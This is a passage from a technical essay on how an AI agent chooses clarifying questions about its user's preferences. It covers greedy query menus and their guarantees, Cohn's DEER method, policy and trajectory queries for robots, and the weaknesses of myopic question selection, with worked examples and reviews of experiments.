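The best pair is B and C. Users 1 and 2 each get 1, and users 3 and 4 each lose 0.01, so the EVOI is (2 − 0.02)/4 = 0.495. The greedy menu achieves 50.5 per cent of this, not 75. Query iteration doesn't help, because A and B are already the agent's best decisions after each pick. The greedy menu does badly because A is the best single decision but adds almost nothing to a menu that contains both B and C.

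Some of the values in this example are negative, so the guarantee doesn't cover EUS either. Adding 10 to every value makes them all non-negative without changing what anyone prefers. The greedy menu's EUS is then 10.25, which is 97.7 per cent of the best menu's 10.495, so the guarantee for EUS holds easily. The two menus' EVOIs are still 0.25 and 0.495.

A weaker guarantee holds for EVOI. The first greedy option is the decision the agent would make without asking, so the EVOI starts at zero, and the gap between the greedy menu and the best menu starts as the best menu's whole EVOI. Each of the remaining k − 1 steps leaves at most (k − 1)/k of the gap that preceded it. The greedy menu therefore achieves at least 1 − ((k − 1)/k)^(k − 1) of the best EVOI. This guarantee holds even if some values are negative, because the argument never uses the value of an empty menu.

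| Options on the menu, k | Guaranteed share of the best EUS, if no value is negative | Guaranteed share of the best EVOI |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 50% |
| 3 | 70.4% | 55.6% |
| 4 | 68.4% | 57.8% |
| 10 | 65.1% | 61.3% |

The example is within 0.51 percentage points of the limit for k = 2, and replacing the −0.01s with numbers closer to zero would bring it even closer. The difference between the two columns shrinks as k grows, so it matters most for short menus, which people find easiest to answer.

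Viappiani and Boutilier correctly state their version for EUS and EPU, but they don't mention that values must be non-negative. This matters even in their own tests on Boston suburbs, where a feature's weight could be anywhere from −1 to 1, so a suburb's value could be negative. Adding a constant can always make the values non-negative, but the guaranteed percentage then applies to the raised values rather than the original ones.

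### When the decisions are policies

Greedy construction tries every option in each round, which is impractical when the options are policies. The robot with 4 actions in each of 20 states has about a trillion policies. *Approximately-Optimal Queries for Planning in Reward-Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2017) shows how to find the next policy for the menu without listing the alternatives.

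The robot knows how its actions affect the world but not what its user wants. It has a finite list of candidate reward functions and a probability ψ(r) for each. Each candidate r gives a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s. The first policy on the menu is the one with the highest expected value. To find it, the robot averages the candidates, weighted by probability, and solves an ordinary planning problem with the average as the reward function. This works because a policy's value is a sum of rewards, so its average value across the candidates equals its value under the average reward.

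For each later policy, let m(r) be the value under r of the best policy already on the menu. The robot then needs the policy π that maximises:

Σ ψ(r) · max( V(π, r) − m(r), 0 ), summed over every r

This is the gain in EUS. A user with reward function r benefits from the new policy only if she prefers it to every policy already offered.

To search over policies, Zhang and colleagues describe each one by its occupancy, x(s, a), the expected number of times the robot will be in state s and take action a. The policy's value under r is the sum of x(s, a) · r(s, a), which is linear in x. A set of numbers x is the occupancy of some policy if none is negative and, in every state, the robot acts as many times as it arrives, counting its start as one arrival. These conditions are also linear, so finding the best policy for a single reward function is a linear program, which standard software solves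 well even when it is very large.

The "max" in the gain is not linear, so the program needs a switch z(r) for each reward function, which must be 0 or 1. It also needs a variable y(r) for the gain that it counts for that user:

maximise Σ ψ(r) · y(r)

subject to, for every r:

y(r) ≤ V(x, r) − m(r) + M · (1 − z(r))

y(r) ≤ M · z(r)

Here M is a number large enough to make a constraint irrelevant. The program counts the user's actual gain, even if negative, when z(r) is 1, and counts zero when z(r) is 0. Since it is maximising, it sets z(r) to 1 for users who would choose the new policy and to 0 for those who would do worse with it. This is a mixed-integer program, meaning that some variables must be whole numbers. Building a menu of k policies requires solving k of these programs. The time grows polynomially with the number of states and actions, but in the worst case the solver may have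 to work through the combinations of z(r) values, which double in number with each extra candidate.

### Policies that suit a group of users

Once the switches are set, the m(r) terms are constants, so the program only has to find the policy with the highest total value for the users whose switches are on. That policy is optimal for the group's average reward function, with each user weighted by her probability.

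Zhang and colleagues prove that the policies on the best menu have the same form. Take any policy on it, and consider the group of users who would pick it. Suppose it were not optimal for the group's average reward function. The robot could replace it with one that was, and the group would gain on average even if all its members had to take the new policy. Everyone else could still have what she picked before. The menu's EUS would rise, which is impossible if it was already the best. (The argument says nothing about a policy that no user would pick, but such a policy adds nothing to the menu.)

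The group can have more than one member, so a policy on the best menu may not be anyone's favourite. Suppose a robot is crossing a field with four rocks. The user wants one of them. Collecting it is worth 3 to her, and each unwanted rock the robot collects subtracts 1 from that value. The robot doesn't know which rock she wants, and all four are equally likely. It can avoid the rocks, collect any one of them, collect rocks 1 and 2, or collect rocks 3 and 4.

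| Path | Wants rock 1 | Wants rock 2 | Wants rock 3 | Wants rock 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids all rocks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Collects rock 1 | 3 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Collects rocks 1 and 2 | 2 | 2 | −2 | −2 |
| Collects rocks 3 and 4 | −2 | −2 | 2 | 2 |

Every path has an expected value of 0 before the robot asks. The best question asks the user to choose between the two paths that collect two rocks, which gives every user a value of 2. Each user would rather have a path that collects only her own rock, but a menu of two such paths has an EUS of 1.

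The greedy method may start with the path that avoids all rocks, since every path is tied. It then adds one of the two-rock paths, say the one through rocks 1 and 2, which gives the menu an EUS of 1. But the menu's value as a question is 2, the same as the best one. A user who would rather avoid the rocks than collect 1 and 2 must want rock 3 or 4, so the robot can collect both. A robot that plans again after the answer can therefore do better than one that follows the policy the user picked.

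The result about groups also limits the search for the best menu. With n candidate reward functions there are 2ⁿ − 1 groups, so a robot with ten candidates needs to consider at most 1,023 policies, however many states there are. With 50 candidates there are about 10¹⁵ groups, too many to search in practice.

### The rock-collection test

Zhang and colleagues tested their method on a larger version of this kind of task. The robot starts in the middle of the southern edge of a 5-by-30 grid. It can move only north, north-east or north-west, so it can't go back for a rock it has passed. On 5 per cent of moves, it goes in one of these directions at random instead. The rocks are divided among ten equally likely reward functions, each of which gives a positive reward for its own rocks and −1 for all the others. The robot can ask the user to choose between two policies.

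The test had three versions. In the first, every wanted rock was worth 1. In the second, wanted rocks were worth 2 under half of the reward functions and 1 under the rest. In the third, they were worth 5 under one reward function and 1 under the other nine, so the most important thing to find out was whether the user had that reward function.

The experiments compared the greedy method with a search for the best pair of policies and with random sampling. The sampling method drew random groups of reward functions, found the best policy for each group's average reward function, and kept the pair with the highest EUS out of 10 or 50 tries. It is a fairly strong baseline because it already uses the result about groups.

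The greedy method was considerably faster than the others, and its questions had a comparable EVOI. They were always better than the best of 10 random pairs. In the version with one unusually valuable set of rocks, they were also better than the best of 50 random pairs and matched the optimal question. Zhang and colleagues explain that a random group is unlikely to lead to a policy that collects those few rocks, while the mixed-integer program searches for whatever adds the most value.

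The comparison with sampling is more reliable than the comparison with the optimum. Zhang and colleagues describe the task as small enough for an exhaustive search and report results for the optimal question with ten reward functions, but later state that they could compute the optimum only with five. Ten should be manageable for a choice between two policies, since 1,023 policies make 522,753 pairs. With five reward functions, the greedy questions were also close to the best ones, which supports the method.

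The experiment shows little about how well the method would work with many more reward functions, which could make the mixed-integer program slow. Zhang and colleagues suggest trying other approximate planning methods in that case. They state the guarantee for EUS rather than EVOI, but the penalties for unwanted rocks can make a policy's value negative, so the figure of 75 per cent doesn't strictly apply to this task, although the guarantee of half the best EVOI does.

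A whole policy is hard for a person to judge, so Zhang and colleagues looked for a question about short sample trajectories that would reveal nearly the same thing as the policy query.

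## What if only some questions are allowed?

The best menu of k decisions is the ideal question, but often the agent can't ask it. Zhang and colleagues point out that when the options are policies, they take a long time to communicate and are hard for people to understand. The options may also be unfamiliar, as Boston homes were to the user moving from Chicago. A traveller choosing between a cheap fare and a refundable one may not know yet whether she will need the refund.

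Designers often decide in advance what kind of question the agent may ask. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) has users compare two profiles of outcomes and give one of three answers. *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (2026) describes a system that may ask only about things its medical knowledge links to a hypothesis still under consideration, and that skips anything the patient has already mentioned. It then picks the remaining question with the highest information gain.

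Information gain doesn't account for the stakes, though, and ranking the list by EVOI requires solving k planning problems for each question. Cohn's dissertation is mainly about a way to avoid both drawbacks.

### Working back from the ideal question

Cohn compares the agent to a human realtor. Two neighbourhoods seem best for a customer, but there is only time to visit one. The customer couldn't say which home across both neighbourhoods would suit her best. The realtor notices that the neighbourhoods differ in how close they are to good schools, and asks whether she has children. No realtor would find that question by going through every possible question in English, or would ask about her favourite house colour instead.

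The realtor starts with a dilemma and looks for a question that would settle it. Cohn's version of this is wishful query projection. The agent works out what it would ask if it could ask any question with k possible answers, then searches its allowed queries for the one that would tell it most about how the user would answer that ideal question. The agent can use the best decision query as its ideal question, because Cohn and colleagues proved that no question with k answers is worth more. *Questions, relevance and relative entropy* considers the similar, abstract problem of selecting, from a family of questions, the one most relevant to answering another.

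Cohn's main algorithm of this kind is Directed Expected Entropy Reduction, or DEER. It has two steps:

1. Find d*, the decision query with the highest EVOI, whether or not the agent may ask it.
2. From the allowed set Q, ask the query q that minimises H(d*|q).

Here H(d*|q) is the uncertainty that the agent expects to have left about the user's answer to d* once she has answered q:

H(d*|q) = Σ Pr(q = j) · H(d* | q = j), summed over the answers j

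In the flight example, an ideal yes/no question offers the cheap and the refundable fare for the same seat. It is worth 8. Suppose the traveller can't answer it, because she doesn't know whether her plans will change. She can say which seat she likes, and whether the meeting she is flying to has a confirmed date. Of travellers who will need a refund, 90 per cent would say that the date is unconfirmed, and so would 20 per cent of the others. The agent compares the two questions like this:

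| The agent asks | Uncertainty left about the ideal answer (nats) | EVOI |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.325 | 0 |
| Window or aisle? | 0.325 | 0.5 |
| Is the date confirmed? | 0.225 | 3.6 |

The seat question gives no clue about which fare she needs, so an agent using DEER asks about the date. If she says the date is unconfirmed, the probability that she will need a refund rises from 0.1 to one third, and the agent buys the refundable fare. An agent using MEDER, which tries to reduce its uncertainty about which of all the bookings is best, would ask about the seat because that question removes 0.69 nats of decision entropy, while the date question removes only 0.10.

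DEER's second step applies the MEDER rule to a shorter list of decisions, the k options in the ideal question. The agent already accounted for the stakes in the first step, when it chose those options for their value.

In the earlier example with six homes, DEER's ideal question compares homes 5 and 6. Since that question isn't allowed, DEER asks the user to choose between homes 1 and 2. This is the best allowed question because the user's choice predicts with certainty how they would answer the ideal one.

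### Where the planning goes

In DEER, the agent plans only in the first step, when it builds one menu of k options. Everything after that is a calculation with probabilities, so adding another 1,000 questions to the list means more probabilities to calculate but no more planning. DEER is therefore efficient under Cohn's definition.

The agent can also save work in the second step by using an identity for entropies:

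H(d*|q) = H(q|d*) − H(q) + H(d*)

The last term is the same for every q, so the agent can rank the allowed queries by H(q|d*) − H(q). This takes k belief updates, one for each possible answer to d*. Without the identity, the agent would have to update its belief for every answer to every allowed query.

The agent still has to look at every question on the list. Cohn accepts this because, without any information about how the questions relate to one another, it is unclear how else an agent could search them in a principled way.

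### How much the substitute can lose

Cohn proved a limit on how much less the chosen question can be worth than the ideal one. If H stands for H(d*|q), measured in nats, then:

EVOI(d*) − EVOI(q) ≤ (1 − e^(−H)) · (Vmax − Vmin)

The proof is the same as for MEDER, except that the k options in d* replace the full list of decisions. If the agent correctly guesses which of these options the user would have picked, she gets exactly what the ideal question would have given her. Since no allowed question is worth more than d*, the same bound applies to how far DEER's choice can fall short of the best allowed question.

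When H is 0.1 nats, the loss is at most 9.5 per cent of the range. When H is ln 2, about 0.69 nats, the limit is 50 per cent, which is a weak guarantee. A fair coin toss has this much uncertainty. If the ideal question has two equally likely answers, an H of ln 2 means that the agent has learned nothing about which one the user would give.

Even a limit of 9.5 per cent can be weak, because the range includes terrible decisions that the agent would never make. In the flight example, the range is 101 but the ideal question is worth only 8, so the agent can't lose more than 8 by choosing a bad question. The bound is below 8 only if H is less than 0.083 nats. For the question about the date, the bound is 20.3, while the true shortfall is 4.4 from the ideal question and zero from the best allowed question.

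An agent that builds its ideal question greedily may incur a further loss, because that target may not be the best question. Cohn puts this loss at up to 1/e of the range, or about 37 per cent (the dissertation misprints it as 0.37 per cent). His figure relies on the 63 per cent guarantee for greedy menus, which doesn't hold for EVOI. Under the guarantee that does hold, the loss is at most a share ((k − 1)/k)^(k − 1) of the ideal question's value, which is half when k is 2. In the flight example, this limit is 4 points, compared with 37 under Cohn's formula.

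### Two ways to choose badly

DEER can fail if no allowed question resembles the ideal one. The agent will still ask the closest match it can find, even if it learns almost nothing from the answer. Another decision query may be worth nearly as much as d* and have an excellent substitute in the allowed set. DEER does not search for such a query, because it fixes the target before considering what the agent can ask.

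It can also fail because a closer resemblance doesn't always mean a more valuable question. An example in the dissertation shows this, although Cohn presents it as a success for DEER. There are four decisions and three equally likely types of user:

| Decision | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −300 | −300 |
| 2 | −300 | 2 | −300 |
| 3 | −300 | −300 | 3 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without asking, the agent would choose decision 4. The ideal yes/no question offers decisions 3 and 4, and is worth 1. But the agent may only ask the user to choose between decisions 1 and 4, or between decisions 2 and 3.

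Asking the user to choose between 1 and 4 is worth a third of a point, because only a type 1 user would pick 1. Asking her to choose between 2 and 3 is worth nothing. A type 1 user finds both options equally terrible and picks one at random, so whichever option the user picks, there is still a one-in-three chance that it would be a disaster for her, and the agent sticks with decision 4.

By Cohn's own numbers, DEER selects the worthless question, although he states that it selects the useful one. The choice between 1 and 4 leaves 0.462 nats of uncertainty about the ideal answer, and the choice between 2 and 3 leaves only 0.318. The second figure is lower because a user who picks 2 can't be of type 3, so she would certainly have answered "4" to the ideal question. The agent can predict her answer perfectly in that case, but it would have acted the same way without asking.

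### Tests on Boston homes

An example built to mislead an algorithm doesn't show how it does on ordinary problems. Cohn tested DEER on the 506 Boston homes from the earlier experiments. The agent could again recommend 15 of them and first ask the user to compare two. A home's value was a weighted sum of its features, and the simulated user's weights came from bell curves with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. The agent represented its belief about the user as a sample of 300 possible users. Each result is an average over 300 trials.

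Cohn compared DEER with an exhaustive search for the best allowed question, with MEDER, and with a random choice. He also compared it with a shortcut that scores questions as if the homes the agent could ask about were the ones it could recommend.

In the first experiment, he drew the homes the agent could ask about independently of the 15 it could recommend. The ideal question was worth 0.9 on average, and even exhaustive search found allowed questions worth at most about two thirds of that. DEER did better than every method except exhaustive search, and its lead over MEDER grew with the number of homes the agent could ask about.

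DEER did this without close matches. On average, its questions left at least 0.35 nats of uncertainty about the ideal answer. At that level the bound allows a loss of 30 per cent of the range, but the actual loss was much smaller. In this setting, questions that predicted the ideal answer better were usually also worth more, and that is enough for DEER to work well.

In the second experiment, Cohn drew the homes the agent could ask about from the 15 it could recommend, so the allowed set more often contained one or both of the ideal question's options. When the set contained all 15 homes, the agent could ask the ideal question. DEER's lead over MEDER widened, and the shortcut was now about as good as DEER. In both experiments, DEER's lead over MEDER was statistically significant only when Cohn measured each method's shortfall from exhaustive search, which varied less between trials than the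 EVOI itself.

### Tests built to make DEER fail

Cohn's third experiment gave the agent a reason to pursue a question it couldn't get answered. He multiplied the values of the last two features of every home the agent could ask about by a factor between 0 and 1. The smaller the factor, the less the user's choices revealed about her preferences for those features. This scaling alone made little difference, because most comparisons between homes also depend on many other features.

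He then added two artificial homes to the list of possible recommendations. All their features were zero except the last two, which were −20 and 10 for one home and 10 and −20 for the other. Each has an expected value of −10, so the agent wouldn't recommend either without asking. But the weights vary so much between users that an agent that always recommended the better of the two would get about 24 on average. The ideal question therefore always compared these two homes, and the answer depended entirely on the two features that the allowed questions barely involved.

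DEER focused on the two risky homes. It did worse than MEDER when the factor was below 0.3, and worse than the shortcut too when the factor was below 0.2. At zero, no allowed question gave any information about the ideal answer, so DEER was no better than a random choice. Exhaustive search did much better at low factors because it ignored the two risky homes and asked questions that helped the agent choose among the rest.

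At higher factors, exhaustive search's questions led the agent to recommend one of the risky homes about a third of the time, which surprised Cohn. DEER's questions did so only about a fifth of the time, even though DEER was the method meant to learn about those homes. DEER tended to pick evenly balanced questions, for which either answer would reduce the uncertainty a little, but often neither was enough to make a risky home worth recommending. The best questions were lopsided, like the one about refunds. One answer barely changed the agent's beliefs, but the other was strong enough evidence to change its recommendation.

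The fourth experiment isolated this weakness. Cohn held the factor at 0.1 and multiplied the negative features of the risky homes by a second number, so that the agent needed stronger evidence before it could recommend one. When this number was below 1, DEER did at least as well as the other approximate methods. As the number rose, DEER's performance fell towards that of random choice. Up to 1.2, the quality of the available matches hardly changed, so the decline came from equally similar questions becoming less useful rather than from a lack of similar questions.

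An agent can partly detect the problem, because it calculates H while choosing. In the third experiment, every method's questions left H above 0.65 nats on average, close to the 0.69 of a coin toss. A value that high suggests that the agent is seeking an answer it can't get. This test isn't reliable, however, since DEER did well in the first experiment even though its matches were far from perfect.

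### Possible repairs

Cohn suggests two changes, which he did not test. The first is to vary the number of options in the ideal question. A target with fewer options is less ambitious but may be easier to match, while one with more options covers decisions that the usual target leaves out. The second is to remove any option whose expected value would barely change whatever the user answered to any allowed question, then choose a new target from the rest. When the allowed questions reveal nothing about the last two features, this would remove both risky homes.

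Calculating the EVOI of a single question requires solving only k planning problems, so an agent can also calculate it for DEER's few closest matches and a few questions chosen by another method, then ask the one with the highest EVOI. The amount of planning still doesn't depend on how many questions are allowed. This would miss a good question that none of the methods had proposed, but it would stop the agent from asking a worthless one when it had a better candidate.

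### Computing time

Cohn timed the methods with up to about 35 homes in one set and 20 in the other. No method took more than 4.5 seconds per question. The exact form of DEER was slow because it compared every pair of homes to find the ideal question, so its time grew with the square of the number of homes it could recommend. When DEER built the ideal question greedily, its time hardly grew, and its questions were about as good in all four experiments.

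He also tried a faster measure of resemblance. When a home's value is a weighted sum of its features, each two-home question divides the possible weights into two regions with a flat boundary between them. The agent can pick the allowed question whose boundary makes the smallest angle with the ideal question's boundary, though this ignores which weights the agent thinks are likely. With greedy construction, this took 10 to 50 milliseconds. It matched DEER closely in the first two experiments, but in the two designed to be difficult, the version with an exact first step was often worse than choosing at random.

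Planning in these timings only meant comparing a few dozen homes, so DEER had little planning time to save. DEER is meant for problems where planning is slow, such as choosing a robot's policy. It should save much more time there, but these timings don't test that case.

### From policies to short paths

Zhang and colleagues applied the idea to robots. Their robot greedily builds a menu of k policies, using the method from the previous section, and then looks for a trajectory query whose answer predicts which policy the user would choose. A trajectory query shows the user k short paths of the same length that start in the same place, and asks which is most like what she would do.

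They assumed that the user picks the path that is closest, on average, to what her favourite policy would do. They measured the distance between two paths by adding up how far apart the robot would be at each step. A path's value to her can be misleading, since a short path may stop before it reaches what she wants. Because the user chooses by distance rather than value, trajectory queries are not decision queries, and building a trajectory query greedily, one path at a time, has no guarantee and can give arbitrarily poor results.

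The robot tries each possible starting place in turn:

1. For each policy on its ideal menu, it finds the reward functions for which that policy is the best on the menu.
2. It draws one of those reward functions and works out the policy that is best for it.
3. It follows that policy for a few steps from the starting place, which gives one path for the question.
4. It calculates how much uncertainty the user's choice among the k paths would leave about her answer to the ideal question.

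Paths can vary by chance, so the robot repeats the drawing and averages the results, 20 times in the experiments. It then asks its question from the starting place that leaves the least uncertainty. (The paper describes this as maximising the score, but the score is the remaining uncertainty, so the robot has to minimise it.)

Step 2 is needed because the k policies the robot already has are compromises, like the path through rocks 1 and 2 in the earlier example, which was nobody's favourite. People who answer by comparing the options with what they would do themselves need to see something they might actually do.

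The experiments compared this method with two rules from earlier work by Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli. Expected Belief Change picks the starting place where the answer should shift the robot's probabilities the most. Query by Disagreement picks the starting place from which different users' favourite policies lead to the paths furthest apart. Neither rule takes into account what the robot will do with the answer.

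The main test was the rock-collection task from the previous section, with paths of four steps and 5 or 10 candidate reward functions. When the question offered two paths, projection produced more valuable questions than either rival rule. The difference was larger in the versions where some users had more at stake than others. In the version with one unusually valuable set of rocks, for instance, projection favors questions that reveal whether the user wants those rocks, because the ideal menu already separates users who do from everyone else. The rival rules select questions based on all the differences between users.

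Projection's lead shrank as the number of paths grew. With five reward functions and four paths, almost any sensible set of paths will come close to identifying the user, so the robot's choice of which distinctions to ask about matters less. With ten reward functions and eight options, all the trajectory queries, including projection, did much worse than the menu of policies, because it is hard to find eight short paths from one starting place that give the robot as much information as eight complete policies would.

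Short menus are probably the more important case in practice. According to *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles* (2025), comparisons between two solutions are the most common query because they take the least mental effort.

Zhang and colleagues also tried a driving task with five possible users. One avoids hitting other cars, one prefers to hit them, and one changes lanes just before a collision. The other two avoid collisions, but one prefers the left-most lane and the other the right-most. When the question offered two paths, projection did as well as the menu of policies it imitates, so replacing policies with short paths caused no measurable loss. Expected Belief Change did worse, but it caught up when the question offered more paths.

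The paper illustrates why with three paths, which lead left, right and straight on into another car. The most valuable question pairs the middle path with either of the others, because the answer reveals whether the user wants to hit the car. Query by Disagreement pairs left with right, which are the furthest apart, so the robot learns only which lane the user prefers. Expected Belief Change rates the pairs about equally, since any answer would shift the robot's probabilities.

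These results come from small simulated tasks, with 40 trials for each point in the rock-collection test, and the robot always knew exactly how the user would choose her answer. Projection also took a few seconds longer per question than the rival rules, because the robot had to build the menu of policies before it could look for paths. Zhang and colleagues think the delay may be worthwhile if the user gets a simpler question to answer.

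## What changes when the agent can ask more than once?

An agent that can ask a follow-up question has to consider more than what each answer is worth by itself, because an answer may be useful only in combination with a later one. With n rounds of questions, the agent needs a query tree, which sets the next question for each sequence of answers. If every question has k possible answers, there are kⁿ paths through the tree. The tree's value has the same form as the value of a single question:

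EVOI(tree) = Σ Pr(path) · V(ψ | path) − V(ψ), summed over the paths

Finding the best tree of questions is hard even when users never make mistakes, so most systems use myopic selection. They choose each question as if it were the last, update the belief after each answer, and choose again.

### Two facts that are worthless apart

Suppose a traveller has parked her car at one of an airport's two terminals and will fly back to one of the two. Her agent must decide whether to book a shuttle between them. The right decision is not to book one (option A) if she lands where she parked, and to book one (option B) if she lands at the other terminal. The right decision is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. The agent gives each terminal a probability of one half, both for where she parked and for where she will land, and treats the two locations as independent.

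Without asking, the agent is right half the time. If it learns that she will land at terminal 1, the car is still equally likely to be at either terminal, so the agent is still right half the time. The landing question and the parking question each have an EVOI of 0, but the two answers together settle the choice and are worth 0.5. If each question lowers the user's utility by 0.1, asking both leaves a net gain of 0.3, but a myopic agent never asks either.

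*Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) calls such pieces of information complements. Their opposites are substitutes. For example, if two people have both seen the same fact, the second person's report adds nothing. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) uses the same two-fact structure as an illustration, but did not observe complements in the tasks it studied, where people made decisions with help from AI.

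Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010) showed in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* how much a myopic agent can lose. In a version of their construction, one of 1,024 decisions is right, and the agent can ask ten questions that each give one binary digit of its number. The ten answers are either all flipped or all correct, with equal probability, and an eleventh question reveals which. Together, the eleven questions always identify the right decision, but each has an EVOI of zero on its own. The agent can also ask questions like "Is it decision 37?", each with an EVOI of 1/1,024. A myopic agent asks these one after another and needs about 512 on average. An agent that maximises information gain about the right decision makes the same mistake.

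### Asking about sets of decisions

The agent would have avoided the problem with the shuttle if its list of questions had included "Will you land where you parked?", which is worth 0.5 by itself. But choosing one question at a time can still fail, even when the agent may ask any question with k possible answers.

Suppose there are four options, all 24 orders of preference are equally likely, and the user values her favourite at 1 and the others at 0. The agent may ask two yes/no questions. If it asks her to compare options 1 and 2, and then to compare the winner with option 3, it finds the best of those three. Option 4 is her favourite a quarter of the time, so the agent is right with probability 0.75. No other pair of comparisons does better. Cohn and colleagues prove that two comparisons cannot always find the best of four options, because they can rule out at most two.

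The agent can always find the user's favourite of four options by asking two questions about sets. It first asks whether her favourite is in the pair {1, 2} or the pair {3, 4}, and then which option in that pair she prefers. Cohn and colleagues call these decision-set queries. A k-answer query offers k sets of decisions and asks which set contains the best one.

A myopic agent has no reason to prefer asking which pair contains the user's favourite over comparing options 1 and 2, because either question raises its chance of being right from 0.25 to 0.5. The difference appears only in the next round, because the comparison leaves three possible favourites, too many for one more yes/no question to separate.

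Cohn and colleagues also prove that no tree of k-answer questions is worth more than the best tree of decision-set queries. Their argument turns the whole tree into one large question:

1. A tree with n rounds has kⁿ paths, so it teaches the agent exactly as much as some single question with kⁿ possible answers.
2. No question with kⁿ answers is worth more than the best menu of kⁿ decisions, by their theorem about single questions.
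3. The agent can find out which decision on that menu the user prefers in n rounds. It splits the menu into k equal groups, asks which group contains the best decision, splits that group, and continues.

The agent therefore only has to choose one menu, but each extra yes/no question doubles the menu's length. For five yes/no questions about 100 options, the menu has 32 options. There are about 1.4 × 10²⁶ such menus, too many to search exhaustively, but an agent that builds the menu greedily, adding the best option at each step, scores only 2,704 candidate menus. With seven questions, the agent doesn't have to choose a menu, because 128 places are enough for all 100 options.

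Cohn and colleagues state that the greedy version is guaranteed to achieve at least 63 per cent of the best EVOI. But as with single menus, that figure applies to the expected utility of selection, and the guarantee for EVOI is 57.8 per cent for two yes/no questions and 62.6 per cent for five.

Cohn and colleagues concede that people would find decision-set queries hard to answer unless the sets match categories they already understand. To say which half of a list of 32 homes contains her favourite, a user may have to look through all 32, and by then she could name it. The number of possible answers is therefore a poor guide to how much effort such a question takes. In theory, any equal split works equally well, so the agent can look for one that is easy to describe. For example, a user may well know that she wants to live in the city rather than the suburbs before she has seen any of the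 homes.

### When choosing one at a time is nearly as good

Myopic selection went wrong with the shuttle because one answer made another question more valuable. Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, describe problems in which this never happens. Let f be a measure of the agent's progress, and let Δ(q | a) be the expected increase in f from asking q when the agent already has the answers a. Then f is adaptive submodular if, for every question q:

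Δ(q | a) ≥ Δ(q | b), whenever b contains all the answers in a and possibly more

It is adaptive monotone if Δ is never negative. When both conditions hold, an agent that always asks the question with the largest Δ, and asks m questions, achieves at least this share of what the best n-round tree achieves:

1 − e^(−m/n)

With the same number of questions, this is about 63 per cent. With twice as many, it is 86 per cent.

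EVOI is adaptive monotone, since free information never has negative value, but it need not be adaptive submodular. Adaptive submodularity requires that no answer raise the value of a question not yet asked. (The options on a single menu do have diminishing returns, but this condition concerns successive questions.) In the shuttle example, the parking question is worth 0 at the start and 0.5 once the agent knows where the traveller will land. The flight example also violates this condition. The refund question is worth 8 at first, but if the traveller mentions that her meeting has no confirmed date, the probability that she will need a refund rises from 0.1 to one third, and the question is then worth 13.3. Its value falls on average over the possible answers about the date, but the condition must hold for every answer.

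Golovin and Krause prove that, without a condition like this, no efficient algorithm can guarantee even a modest share of the best result for every problem of this kind. The proof relies on standard assumptions in complexity theory.

One remedy is to choose questions by a different measure that does satisfy the condition. Golovin and colleagues link every pair of user types that need different decisions, and weight each link by the product of the two types' probabilities. An answer removes a link when it rules out either type. The agent asks the question expected to remove the most weight relative to the effort of answering it, and stops when no links remain.

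The shuttle example has four types of user and four links, each with a weight of 1/16. The landing question cuts three links and the parking question cuts the last one. Both questions now have a positive score, so the agent asks both. In the coded-digits problem, the number of questions this method needs grows with the logarithm of the number of user types, while the number a myopic EVOI agent needs grows almost in proportion to the number of user types.

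Golovin and colleagues bound the expected cost of their method at 2 ln(1/p) + 1 times that of the cheapest plan, where p is the probability of the rarest type. This bound is already loose for 1,000 equally likely types, where the factor is 14.8. Its proof also relies on a theorem about minimum cost that *Minimum Cost Adaptive Submodular Cover* (2022) describes as something Golovin and Krause "claimed". The current version of Golovin and Krause's paper gives a weaker bound, the square of a logarithm. *Lower Bound on the Greedy Approximation Ratio for Adaptive Submodular Cover* (2024) cites another proof, whose factor also depends on the number of questions and their cost. The guarantee of 63 per cent for a fixed number of questions is a separate result.

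Cutting links also ignores the stakes. In the flight example, the seat question cuts a weight of 0.27 and the refund question only 0.11, so the agent asks about the seat first. *Submodular Surrogates for Value of Information* (Chen, Javdani and colleagues, 2015) partly corrects this by letting the designer set a tolerance, so that any decision within that tolerance of the best one counts as right. The agent stops when a single decision is right for every type of user who remains. With a tolerance of 1, a wrong seat no longer matters and the refund question is enough. In a test on film ratings from 943 people, the agent asked a user to compare pairs of films to find the kind she liked, and the method needed fewer questions than myopic EVOI. When a robot had to locate a button by touch, the two methods did about equally well, probably because a few touches were enough.

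### How much myopic selection loses in practice

Cohn tested myopic selection on two small planning problems. In one, the agent makes two moves through a branching tree of states. In the other, it crosses a grid of nine squares to reach a goal. It was unsure either where its moves would lead or what reward each state would bring, and could ask about one move or one state at a time. Cohn let it ask two questions and compared its choices with the best fixed pair, which he found with hindsight by trying every pair on 10,000 simulated worlds. The figures show how much the answers improved the agent's plan:

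| Task | Random pair | Best fixed pair | Two myopic choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree, questions about moves | 0.0254 | 0.0379 | 0.0386 |
| Grid, questions about moves | 0.640 | 1.25 | 1.17 |
| Tree, questions about rewards | 0.0907 | 0.0968 | 0.0960 |
| Grid, questions about rewards | 1.60 | 2.13 | 2.31 |

The myopic agent did at least as well as the best fixed pair of questions, and twice did better. It could not look ahead, but it could use each answer to choose its next question, whereas a fixed pair is chosen before any answer is heard. The best query tree would both look ahead and adapt, but Cohn did not compute it because the answers were continuous and there were infinitely many trees. The experiment therefore shows that adapting can make up for not looking ahead, but it does not show how far the myopic agent was from the optimum.

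*Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) measured the effect of looking ahead in simulated games of Twenty Questions about animals, with candidate questions written by GPT-5. An agent that considered only the next answer had the fewest animals still possible after one question. After two questions, it had about 28.0 left, compared with 25.8 for an agent that looked two steps ahead. After three, it had 20.3 left, compared with 18.0 for an agent that looked three steps ahead. In both cases, considering only the next answer left roughly a tenth more animals, though the methods agreed more often later in the game. The test considered only a sample of questions, so a full search might find a larger gap.

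Myopic EVOI did much worse in an experiment by Golovin and colleagues. The task was to identify, from noisy answers, which of four economic theories best described how a simulated person chose between lotteries. Questions chosen by myopic EVOI identified the right theory significantly less often than random ones.

### When to stop asking

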